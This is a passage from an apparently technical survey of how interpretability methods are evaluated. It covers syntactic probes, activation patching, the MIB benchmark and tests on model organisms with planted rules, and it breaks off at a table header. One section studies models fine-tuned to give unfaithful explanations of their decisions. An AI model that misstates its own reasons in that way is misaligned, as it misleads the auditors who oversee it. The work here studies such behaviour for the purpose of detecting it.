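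| Method | Average effect | Effect after adjusting for the control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search has almost three times the raw effect of a probe, but it falls to third place once the control is taken into account. It trains its direction on the model's outputs until the edit produces the desired answer, so it can also learn to force an arbitrary answer. It even found an effect in an untrained model. Choosing a method by raw effect alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice, at least for studying how the model handles grammar.

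Arora and colleagues also traced how information moves through a model. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", the word "any" is acceptable because of "No". In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the information moved from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to "landed" before it affected the prediction. The rules of grammar don't specify this route, so they provide a weaker check on a claim about a circuit than on a claim about which input word mattered.

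### Do syntactic probes predict grammatical performance?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) used 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters to test whether a model is good at grammar when a probe can read a sentence's structure from its activations.

They trained three types of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. One of them learns to place words in a space where the distance between two words matches the number of grammatical links between them. They measured the share of links each probe recovered correctly on BLiMP's acceptable sentences, and tested whether that share predicted the model's BLiMP accuracy.

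None of the probes was a statistically significant predictor of accuracy across all of BLiMP. The best explained about 5% of the variation between models, and one explained none. For subject-verb agreement, where sentence structure should matter most, better scores on each of the three probes went with slightly lower accuracy, though not significantly. Two probes did predict how well models match words like "themselves" to their nouns. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

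With only 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The best overall result corresponds to about 0.28, so the comparison between models can't rule out a modest correlation. The sentence-level results are more convincing. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult test sets and checked whether a probe found the one link that decides the answer, such as the link from subject to verb. On three of the sets, for most models, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in roughly 40–60% of cases, which is about as often as two coin flips would differ.

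*Derivational Probing* (2025) suggests that agreement errors in BERT are related to the layer where the overall sentence structure becomes readable. When the models got agreement wrong, the structure tended to appear too early in the smaller of the two versions tested and too late in the larger one. But the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences, so the opposite patterns could easily be noise.

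These findings are consistent with CausalGym, where editing along a probe's direction did change the verb. CausalGym's probe looked for one property that the answer depends on, while Agarwal and colleagues probed for the structure of whole sentences and made no edits. A syntactic probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence about what a model can do with grammar. Testing the model on minimal pairs is an easier and more direct way to measure that.

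### Agreement tests in current circuit research

Researchers still use these tasks. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding circuits and evaluates it on twelve tasks, three of which are versions of subject-verb agreement. One of the three uses material from BLiMP. The models were GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which are tiny by current standards.

Researchers usually find circuits by comparing a prompt with an altered version of it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the circuit can depend on the design of that pair. Their method uses paraphrases of the same prompt instead. On the BLiMP task, the top ten attention heads it identified accounted for more of the behaviour than those chosen by three established methods.

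Their results also show why one grammatical task isn't enough. They identified two components of GPT-2 Small as specialised for agreement, but these components also had clear effects on two tasks about gender. Testing only agreement would not have revealed those effects.

### What these tests are good for

The best argument for syntactic tests is that inputs can be paired so that they differ only in the feature being tested. If changing "author" to "authors" changes the model's prediction from "is" to "are", the changed word caused the difference, because everything else in the input stayed the same. Few other tests offer such a clear fact to check an explanation against. The data is also easy to produce, since templates can generate thousands of items and CausalGym needs only 400 training and 100 test examples per task. Testers can make the items harder in a controlled way, for instance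 by adding a distracting noun.

The main argument against syntactic tests is that they cover little of what current models do. The inputs are mostly single sentences, and the explanation only has to account for a choice between two words. An explanation of why an agent deleted a file may involve instructions from many pages earlier, several tool calls and a plan that the model could have worded in many ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on grammar, explicitly limits its scope to a narrower subject than agents and tool use. None of the studies above checked whether the methods that do best on agreement also do best on reasoning or agent work.

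A pass therefore supports a narrow claim, such as "in this model, on sentences of this kind, the method finds the word that controls the verb's number". Even that claim holds only if the method beats random scores and the last-word rule on sentences with a distracting noun of the opposite number. For patching, the survey adds that results should hold across different words, templates and distractors, since otherwise the researcher may have found a pathway specific to one prompt. A pass is a good reason to try the method on something harder, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the method would find deception.

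A failure can be more informative than a pass, provided the tester first rules out problems with the item. The model must get the verb right, and changing only the subject's number must change its answer. The sentence should contain no second cue to the subject's number, such as "few" or an earlier verb with the same subject. The explanation should also be contrastive, addressing the choice between "is" and "are". If the method still ranks other words above the subject, nobody should rely on it to trace connections between distant words in that model, because longer texts will contain many more distracting words and have no known correct answer to check against.

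Even then, the method may be useful for other work. LIMSSE failed the agreement test but was still the best choice for finding the sentences that led a network to classify a review as positive.

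## Causal intervention tests

In a causal intervention test, the tester changes an activation while the model runs and measures how the output changes. An explanation passes if it predicted the change. A tester with white-box access can run this test even when there are no rules like those of grammar to check an explanation against, as is the case for most of what a language model does.

### Activation patching, step by step

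The tester makes four choices before running anything:

1. two inputs that differ in one respect
2. a number that measures the behaviour
3. the component to edit
4. the value to put in its place.

In activation patching, the replacement value is the same component's activation on the other input.

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it is among the most studied in the field. The paired prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. A suitable measure is the logit difference,

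$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Suppose $m$ is 3 on the original prompt (the clean run) and −2 on the altered one (the corrupted run). The tester runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with that head's output from the clean run. If $m$ rises to 1.5, the patch has recovered

$$\frac{1.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{3.5}{5} = 70\%$$

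of the difference. Another head might recover 60% by itself, because two heads can carry the same information, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

The opposite edit puts the corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the model depends on the head. The two edits can give quite different results. If a second head also carries the name, $m$ might fall only from 3 to 2.8. Papers should therefore state the direction of the patch. In *Beyond Patching*, for example, Zhang and colleagues define their score by restoring clean activations but describe the plotted results as inserting corrupted ones.

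Exact patching takes one run per edit, and even GPT-2 Small has roughly 10,000 connections between its components. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. If $a$ is the current activation and $a'$ the replacement, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m,$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient, or how fast $m$ changes as $a$ changes. One pass backwards through the model gives the gradients for all components. The estimate can be poor when $m$ barely responds to small changes but responds strongly to large ones. A variant with integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

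### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

For a claimed circuit $C$, the tester needs four measurements. Let $m(M)$ be the score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score after replacing every component. Let $m(C)$ be the score after replacing everything outside the circuit, and $m(\bar C)$ the score after replacing only the circuit. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

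Both are ideally 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratios. It calls the first one faithfulness and the ratio in the second formula completeness, so its ideal completeness is 0.

If the circuit alone scores 2.5 in the earlier example and the model without the circuit scores 0.5, sufficiency is $4.5/5 = 0.9$, but necessity is only $1 - 2.5/5 = 0.5$. The circuit can do nearly the whole task, but the rest of the model can still do half of it.

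Specificity concerns behaviour that the edit should leave alone. One simple measure is

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{answer stays the same after the edit} \mid \text{unrelated prompt}).$$

An edit that does nothing scores 1, so this number means little without the effect on the target behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested sets of components from GPT-2 Small on twelve tasks by restricting the residual stream to the directions those components use. One component raised the logit difference by 0.59 and 0.82 on two tasks about countries and changed it by at most 0.11 on the other ten. A set of nine attention heads from the first three layers raised it on all twelve tasks. These heads clearly matter for recalling a capital city, but it would be wrong to call them the circuit for that task because their effect is not specific to it.

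### Interchange interventions

Patching shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents. To test whether it represents a named variable, the tester writes the proposed algorithm as a small program, makes the same swap in the program and the model, and compares their answers.

Suppose the claim is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. A program that adds this way has a carry variable, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the tester runs the program on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to its value from 30 + 47, the program returns 32 instead of 42. The tester then runs the model on 17 + 25, but replaces only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from the model's run on 30 + 47. The claim passes on this pair if the model also outputs 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the program and model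 give the same output after the swap.

That part of the activation is rarely a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which had the largest raw effect in CausalGym, learns a rotation $R$ of the activation so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the variable. The edit is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $D$ selects those coordinates. Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the program's answers, while the model's weights stay fixed.

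The difficulty of the test depends on the choice of pairs. With random pairs of addition problems, swapping the carry leaves the correct answer unchanged about half the time, so an edit that did nothing would pass on those pairs. A good test set includes many pairs for which the answer has to change.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of prompts and scores, which made results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed both. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has four tasks:

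- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set.

The language models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small appears only in the IOI results because it scores at most 9% on the other tasks. Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model to solve IOI with a known circuit. The benchmark has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find variables. In both tracks, the final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects absent from the public data.

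In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's connections by importance. The evaluators build circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of connections to all of them, and compute the sufficiency $f(C_k)$ of each, where $k$ is the share of connections included. Two scores summarise the curve:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when the circuits do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 when the circuits score the right answer above the alternatives by exactly the same margin as the full model. The two differ because some of the model's components reduce that margin. Leaving those components out improves CPR but makes the circuit a less accurate description of the model.

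These are some of the CMD results, where lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Colour questions, Gemma | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching on connections, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same, averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching on connections, single gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
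| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The method in the first row had the best average on both scores. Methods that rank whole components did badly, partly because the scoring treats a circuit that includes a component as also including all of that component's outgoing connections.

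A CMD near 0 doesn't mean the circuit is small enough for a person to study. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections make up only about 1% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% and worked perfectly from 2% would still score about 0.015. For anyone who wants a small circuit, the value of $f$ at that size is more useful.

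In the causal variable track, a method has to find the part of an activation that carries a named variable, and interchange interventions decide whether it succeeded. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Method | Position of the right answer (easy science, Gemma) | Carried 1 (addition, Llama) | Country of a city (RAVEL, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
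| DAS | 76 (88) | 52 (66) | 57 (67) |
| Selected dimensions of the raw activation | 63 (80) | 52 (64) | 50 (64) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 47 (61) | 51 (62) |
| Selected SAE features | 54 (70) | 41 (60) | 48 (56) |
| Whole activation | 43 (74) | 35 (46) | 49 (57) |

DAS had the best results overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the proposed algorithm to construct its features. SAE features almost never beat the ordinary dimensions of the activation, although the same supervised procedure selected both.

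No method found convincing evidence of a variable for the carried 1, and on Gemma all of them performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may lack this variable or store it in a form that the methods can't detect. The first explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's tracing suggested that Claude doesn't add by carrying.

Best-layer scores can overstate how well a method works. On the science questions, swapping the whole activation scores 100% at the best layer of both models tested when the target is the answer itself rather than its position. Close to the output, this swap copies the finished answer along with everything else in the activation.

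### RAVEL and the need for specificity

The third column uses part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that Mueller and colleagues added to the variable track. It tests whether a method can separate a city's country, continent and language. If the tester replaces the country information for Paris with that for Tokyo, a prompt asking for the country of Paris should produce "Japan", but one asking for its language should still produce "French".

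Half of the prompts ask about the edited attribute and half about another, so an edit that changes every attribute, or none, fails on about half of them. This is why swapping the whole activation averages between 46% and 49% on Gemma. Without the prompts about other attributes, that swap could have looked like a success. DAS averages 57% for countries, which is only modestly better.

### Later results on the benchmark

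Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit methods and one team submitted two variable methods. No circuit method won throughout:

- An ensemble that averages four existing methods got the best CPR on IOI with GPT-2 Small (2.43). The team's own paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), also claims the lowest CMD, but other entries had lower CMD on this task.
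- A method that discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples did well on IOI. On the colour questions with Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for simple attribution patching.
- A method that scores whole paths through the network got a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 Small, but 0.57 on the same task with Qwen.

The two circuit scores can also refer to different circuits. On IOI with Gemma, attribution patching with gradients averaged between inputs has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. The same circuits can't have both scores, because sufficiency that differs from 1 by only 0.04 on average can't average 3.20. The evaluators must have built two sets of circuits with the same method, and the circuits used for CPR favor the right answer about three times as strongly as the model does. Anyone who reports both scores should publish both sets of circuits.

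Both new variable methods add non-linear functions to DAS. On RAVEL with Llama, one of them raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. It did no better than DAS on the carried 1 in arithmetic.

Arora and colleagues, in their 2026 study of neurons, report that an attribution method called RelP did best on the benchmark. RelP computes gradients on a copy of the model that replaces non-linear steps with linear approximations, and the researchers then test the resulting circuit on the original model. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect sufficiency and necessity. Circuits built from the MLPs' internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from their outputs, so a circuit's small size may partly reflect how the researchers divided up the model.

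### The replacement value can change the ranking

A tester who removes a component has to put something in its place. Common choices are zero, the component's average activation, its activation on a paired prompt, and a value trained to do as little damage as possible.

Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on connections with different replacement values. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, the method had a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better) with activations from the paired prompt and 0.28 with average activations. Information flow routes, which use no intervention, also had a CMD of 0.28. The choice of replacement can therefore move a method from near the top of the table to the middle.

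Methods that use activations from the paired prompt to find the circuit have a partly circular advantage, because the evaluation uses those activations too. On the model with the known circuit, where the score measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, using averages did slightly better than using paired prompts (0.78 against 0.73).

The paired prompt also helps define the task. If the tester replaces a name with a random third name, the experiment measures how the model chooses the correct name over an unrelated one, which may involve different components than choosing between Mary and John. To avoid this mismatch, testers can choose a pair that fits the claim before seeing any results, then repeat the test with a second replacement value. If the circuit passes with only one of the two values, the paper should report that.

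The paraphrase method in *Beyond Patching* ranks components without prompt pairs. Zhang and colleagues take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each and compute how the model's error would change with each of its weights. They average over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording, then use a matrix decomposition to extract the main directions shared across examples. A component scores highly if it contributes strongly to those directions in a layer where the examples agree.

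On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the ten heads that the method ranked highest all belong to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did equally well. But Zhang and colleagues still used pairs of clean and corrupted prompts to test the ranking, so their evaluation depends on how those pairs were designed.

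### Activations that the model never produces

A patched activation combines values from two runs, and no real input may produce that combination. If none does, the model's response provides little evidence about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural and edited activations for three techniques: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In each case, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

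An edit that moves an activation outside its normal range doesn't always matter. If the next layer is unaffected by movement in that direction, the edit has the same effect as one that stayed within the range. To show how it can matter, Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active and to class B otherwise. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third.

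Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation makes the network answer A. But for one of the two class B inputs, only the third unit becomes active, a pathway that natural inputs never use. A researcher who looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that the added vector triggers the network's normal way of recognising A. In an extended version of the network, the same edited activation also produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others.

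Grant and colleagues propose a remedy that adds a penalty while DAS learns its rotation. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended variable values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. On artificial data, closer activations were also associated with better results on classes not used in training. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they have no general way to identify harmful cases. They recommend reporting the distance and repeating the edit in different contexts.

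*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, automates such a check. It records a component's normal activations, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and flags a patched activation $a$ if

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)} > 2.$$

It labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise. A distance limit of 2 can be too low. If a component has 64 dimensions and its activations follow a normal distribution, a typical activation has a distance of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so the limit would flag almost everything. A tester should set the limit from natural activations that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A patch labeled harmless because it has a small effect in one context may have a large effect in another, as in the example with class C.

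### Other components can take over

A component can have low necessity because it does nothing, or because another part of the model replaces it when it is switched off. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the second case when they mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Some heads in the circuit copy the correct name to the output, and when those are switched off, other heads, which they named backup name movers, do the copying instead.

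Patching one connection at a time can miss redundancy. If either of two heads can supply the name, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. This may partly explain a surprising result in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. On the model with the known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 0.5 is chance), although it measures each connection's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues note that these separate effects may not predict the effect of removing several connections together. They also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, so interactions may not be the whole explanation.

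The remedy is to remove suspected substitutes together and report necessity for the whole circuit. Some methods consider many connections at once by learning which ones can be switched off without changing the output. The benchmark included one such method, which performed about as well as attribution patching on IOI, so considering many connections at once doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### Several circuits can pass

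In Arora and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP neurons reproduced subject-verb agreement about as well as circuits of similar size made of SAE features. The two kinds of circuit may describe the same computation, or they may differ in ways the test didn't examine. More precise sufficiency and necessity scores wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

Besides the choice of pairs, the wording of the prompts also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which circuits found with one template did not always work on paraphrases.

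A tester can repeat the circuit search with new seeds, templates and replacement values, then measure how much the resulting circuits overlap. If two circuits differ, the tester looks for an edit for which they predict different outputs, as with the two-component network described earlier. If the tester finds none, the accurate wording is "a circuit that reproduces the behaviour".

### A flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm

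DAS uses a rotation to look for a variable, but the definition of an interchange intervention test also allows more complicated mappings. This is a weakness because, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved, unrestricted mappings can perfectly match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, can lead to every possible output and has room for the algorithm's variables.

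In the proof, the mapping does the computation rather than the network. If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the algorithm's output after the swap, then produce an activation that makes the network give that output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can make a model appear to implement an algorithm for a task it can't do. They tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification (IOI), using an algorithm with one variable, which recorded the order in which the names appear. When the mapping was an eight-layer neural network, interchange accuracy was close to 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear mapping came close to that only for the fully trained model. But in another experiment, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every mapping, apparently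 because the mapping was too small. Sutter and colleagues also note that their proof that such mappings exist doesn't show that one can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

Non-linear methods have made gains on RAVEL, but Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls. The obvious one is to train the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights. A tester should also report accuracy for mappings of increasing complexity and keep some cities out of training. A linear mapping that does well on the trained model and badly on the random copy is much stronger evidence that the model has the variable than a perfect score from a large mapping.

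### What a pass supports

Suppose the patched head from the first example recovers an average of 70% of the difference across 1,000 new pairs of names, far more than random heads do, and the result holds for a second template. The tester can then claim that the head's output has a causal effect on which of two names the model prefers in these kinds of prompts. To claim that the head is necessary, the tester needs to make the opposite edit. To claim that it identifies the indirect object, the tester needs interchange interventions that separate this role from others, such as tracking the order of the names.

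Even a strong result may not cover the model's mistakes. In the variable track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the evaluators discard every example on which the model gets either the original or the paired prompt wrong. An auditor who wants to know why a model fails needs examples of failure and a measure that compares the wrong answer to the right one.

A method can also find the right components but describe them wrongly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that circuit benchmarks score how well a method locates a circuit, while explanations of what the circuit's parts do remain largely untested. It introduces a benchmark, built on models with known circuits, for AI agents that write such explanations.

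## Tests on models with planted behaviour

When researchers have no known correct explanation to test an interpretability method against, they can create one. They train a language model to follow a known rule or show a known habit, apply the method to the trained model, and check whether the resulting explanation matches the planted behaviour. Papers usually call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

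A correct explanation is weaker evidence that an interpretability method works if the model would have stated the planted rule when asked, or if the training that planted it left traces that ordinary training doesn't leave. Recent work has measured both problems.

### When the model would have told you anyway

An auditor might conclude from a model's SAE features that the model favours used cars. If asking the model directly would have given the same answer, the SAE added nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark to remove it.

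Each Pando model reads a description with ten fields, such as a car's brand, condition and price, and answers yes or no. Its answers follow a randomly drawn decision tree. A tree of depth 1 depends on one field, for example yes for a used car and no for a new one. A tree of depth 4 uses four fields and has 15 branching points. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of each tree and kept only models that followed it on more than 95% of new inputs. They varied what the training taught the model to say about its reasons:

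- In the no-explanation condition, it learned only to answer yes or no.
- In the faithful condition, it also learned to give the true reason.
- In the unfaithful condition, it learned to give a reason from a second tree that uses entirely different fields.

There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of four depths, three conditions and three scenarios (buying a car, choosing a film and spotting a policy violation).

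In the test, GPT-5.1 sees ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those ten inputs, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage predicted correctly, averaged over depths and scenarios. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 percentage points.

| Information added to the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
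|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model writes after its answer and "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No language model: a vote among decision trees that fit the ten cases | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

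Asking the model worked better than any white-box method when the model had learned to explain itself truthfully. When its explanations were absent or misleading, the two attribution methods improved on the ten cases alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement.

Attribution helped more with identifying the right fields than with recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each inferred rule with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Knowing that price matters doesn't reveal the price at which the answer changes, and ten cases are often too few to determine it. With only three cases, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

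The voting program in the last row of the table uses no information from inside the model, yet it came within about 3 points of RelP in every condition and within 0.2 points when explanations were misleading. It has an advantage because it is built to assume that the rule is a decision tree. Still, its scores suggest that the ten cases contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so some of the gain from attribution may come from making that information easier to use.

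### What the tools were reading

One depth-1 model answered "yes" for used cars and "no" for new ones. For a used BMW, RelP gave "condition" the highest score, 7.85, followed by "price" at 6.82. The logit lens mostly showed that the model favoured "yes" from the middle layers on. Many of the top SAE features had labels about code, legal standards or artistic expression. When the testers supplied "yes, because", the model added nothing.

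To see whether this pattern was general, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into a score for each of five fields, across 80 car-purchase models. For the logit lens, the score was the logit of the field's name. For SAEs, it was the total activation of features whose labels mentioned the field. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which field it was, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the field was in that model's rule:

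| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, weighted towards rare ones | 33% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives a field a similar score whether or not the model uses it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the logit lens shows how the model represents the task, while gradients track the computation that leads to the decision.

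Two features of the set-up favour attribution. First, each field occupies its own few words in the prompt, so a score per word converts easily into a score per field. A motive that no particular word expresses would be harder to find with attribution. Second, the SAEs were trained on the ordinary Gemma model, before anyone planted a rule. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data might have kept the models closer to what the SAEs had learned, but it did not help in the smaller set of models where Zhong and colleagues tried it.

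Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also spent about 25 hours improving the procedure. After 78 variants, the procedure scored only 1 to 2 points higher than RelP.

### A limit on what white-box access can add

Let $D$ be the observed cases, $V$ what the model says about its reasons, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Zhong and colleagues prove that

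$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. If the model states its complete rule, the answer follows from $V$ and $X$, so $I$ is 0 and no tool can help.

Suppose $I$ is 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, where a completely unpredictable yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit. The limit is then

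$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.005} = \sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05,$$

so even a perfect predictor gains at most 5 points. Cutting the information to a twenty-fifth, 0.0002 nats, lowers the limit only to 1 point. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points, which rules out nothing, because even guessing gets half of all yes-or-no answers right.

The limit applies to perfect predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A tool that only reorganised the ten cases would have $I = 0$ but could still raise GPT-5.1's score, so a higher score doesn't prove that the tool found information unavailable from outside the model. A better check is to compare the tool with a strong black-box analysis of the same cases, such as the voting program.

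### Traces of the training itself

A planted behaviour can also be easy to find for reasons unrelated to how the model carries it out. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a single narrow topic. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

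$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\big).$$

Decoding $\bar\delta_j$ into words often revealed the topic, and so did using it as a steering vector. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When Minder and colleagues steered this model with $\bar\delta_j$ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

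The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 that received these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The likely cause is overfitting. All the training texts share a theme, so the model learns to shift its activations towards that theme even when the text is about something else. Removing the shift made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A behaviour that a model learns from a small part of a varied training set may leave no such shift.

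### Same habit, different training

If the training leaves traces, the choice of training method could determine how well an interpretability method scores. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), using 61 models based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when food comes up, and mentioning submarines when discussing military topics.

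Six of the variants come from three training methods, each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The first method fine-tunes the model on chats that show the habit, and the second on documents, such as news articles, that contain it. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the one with the habit. The seventh variant uses data from OLMo's original DPO stage, altered to include the habit, to approximate how a habit might arise in normal development.

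A model that mentions submarines more often is easier to detect, regardless of how it was trained. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the variants showed each habit about equally often. On OLMo, for instance, the main submarine models mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of replies to military prompts. The researchers left out the models that had learned this habit from documents, because on OLMo a language model could often guess the habit from their ordinary output alone.

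The success of the interpretability methods still varied widely. The clearest numbers are for activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using one identified the habit. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models, called students, to imitate the output of a teacher from the other model family. The student rows cover only students whose teachers had learned the habit through training, not those whose teachers had followed an instruction in the prompt. They also leave out one student that wrote incoherent text and the students of the excluded submarine models.

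| Models | Habit identified |
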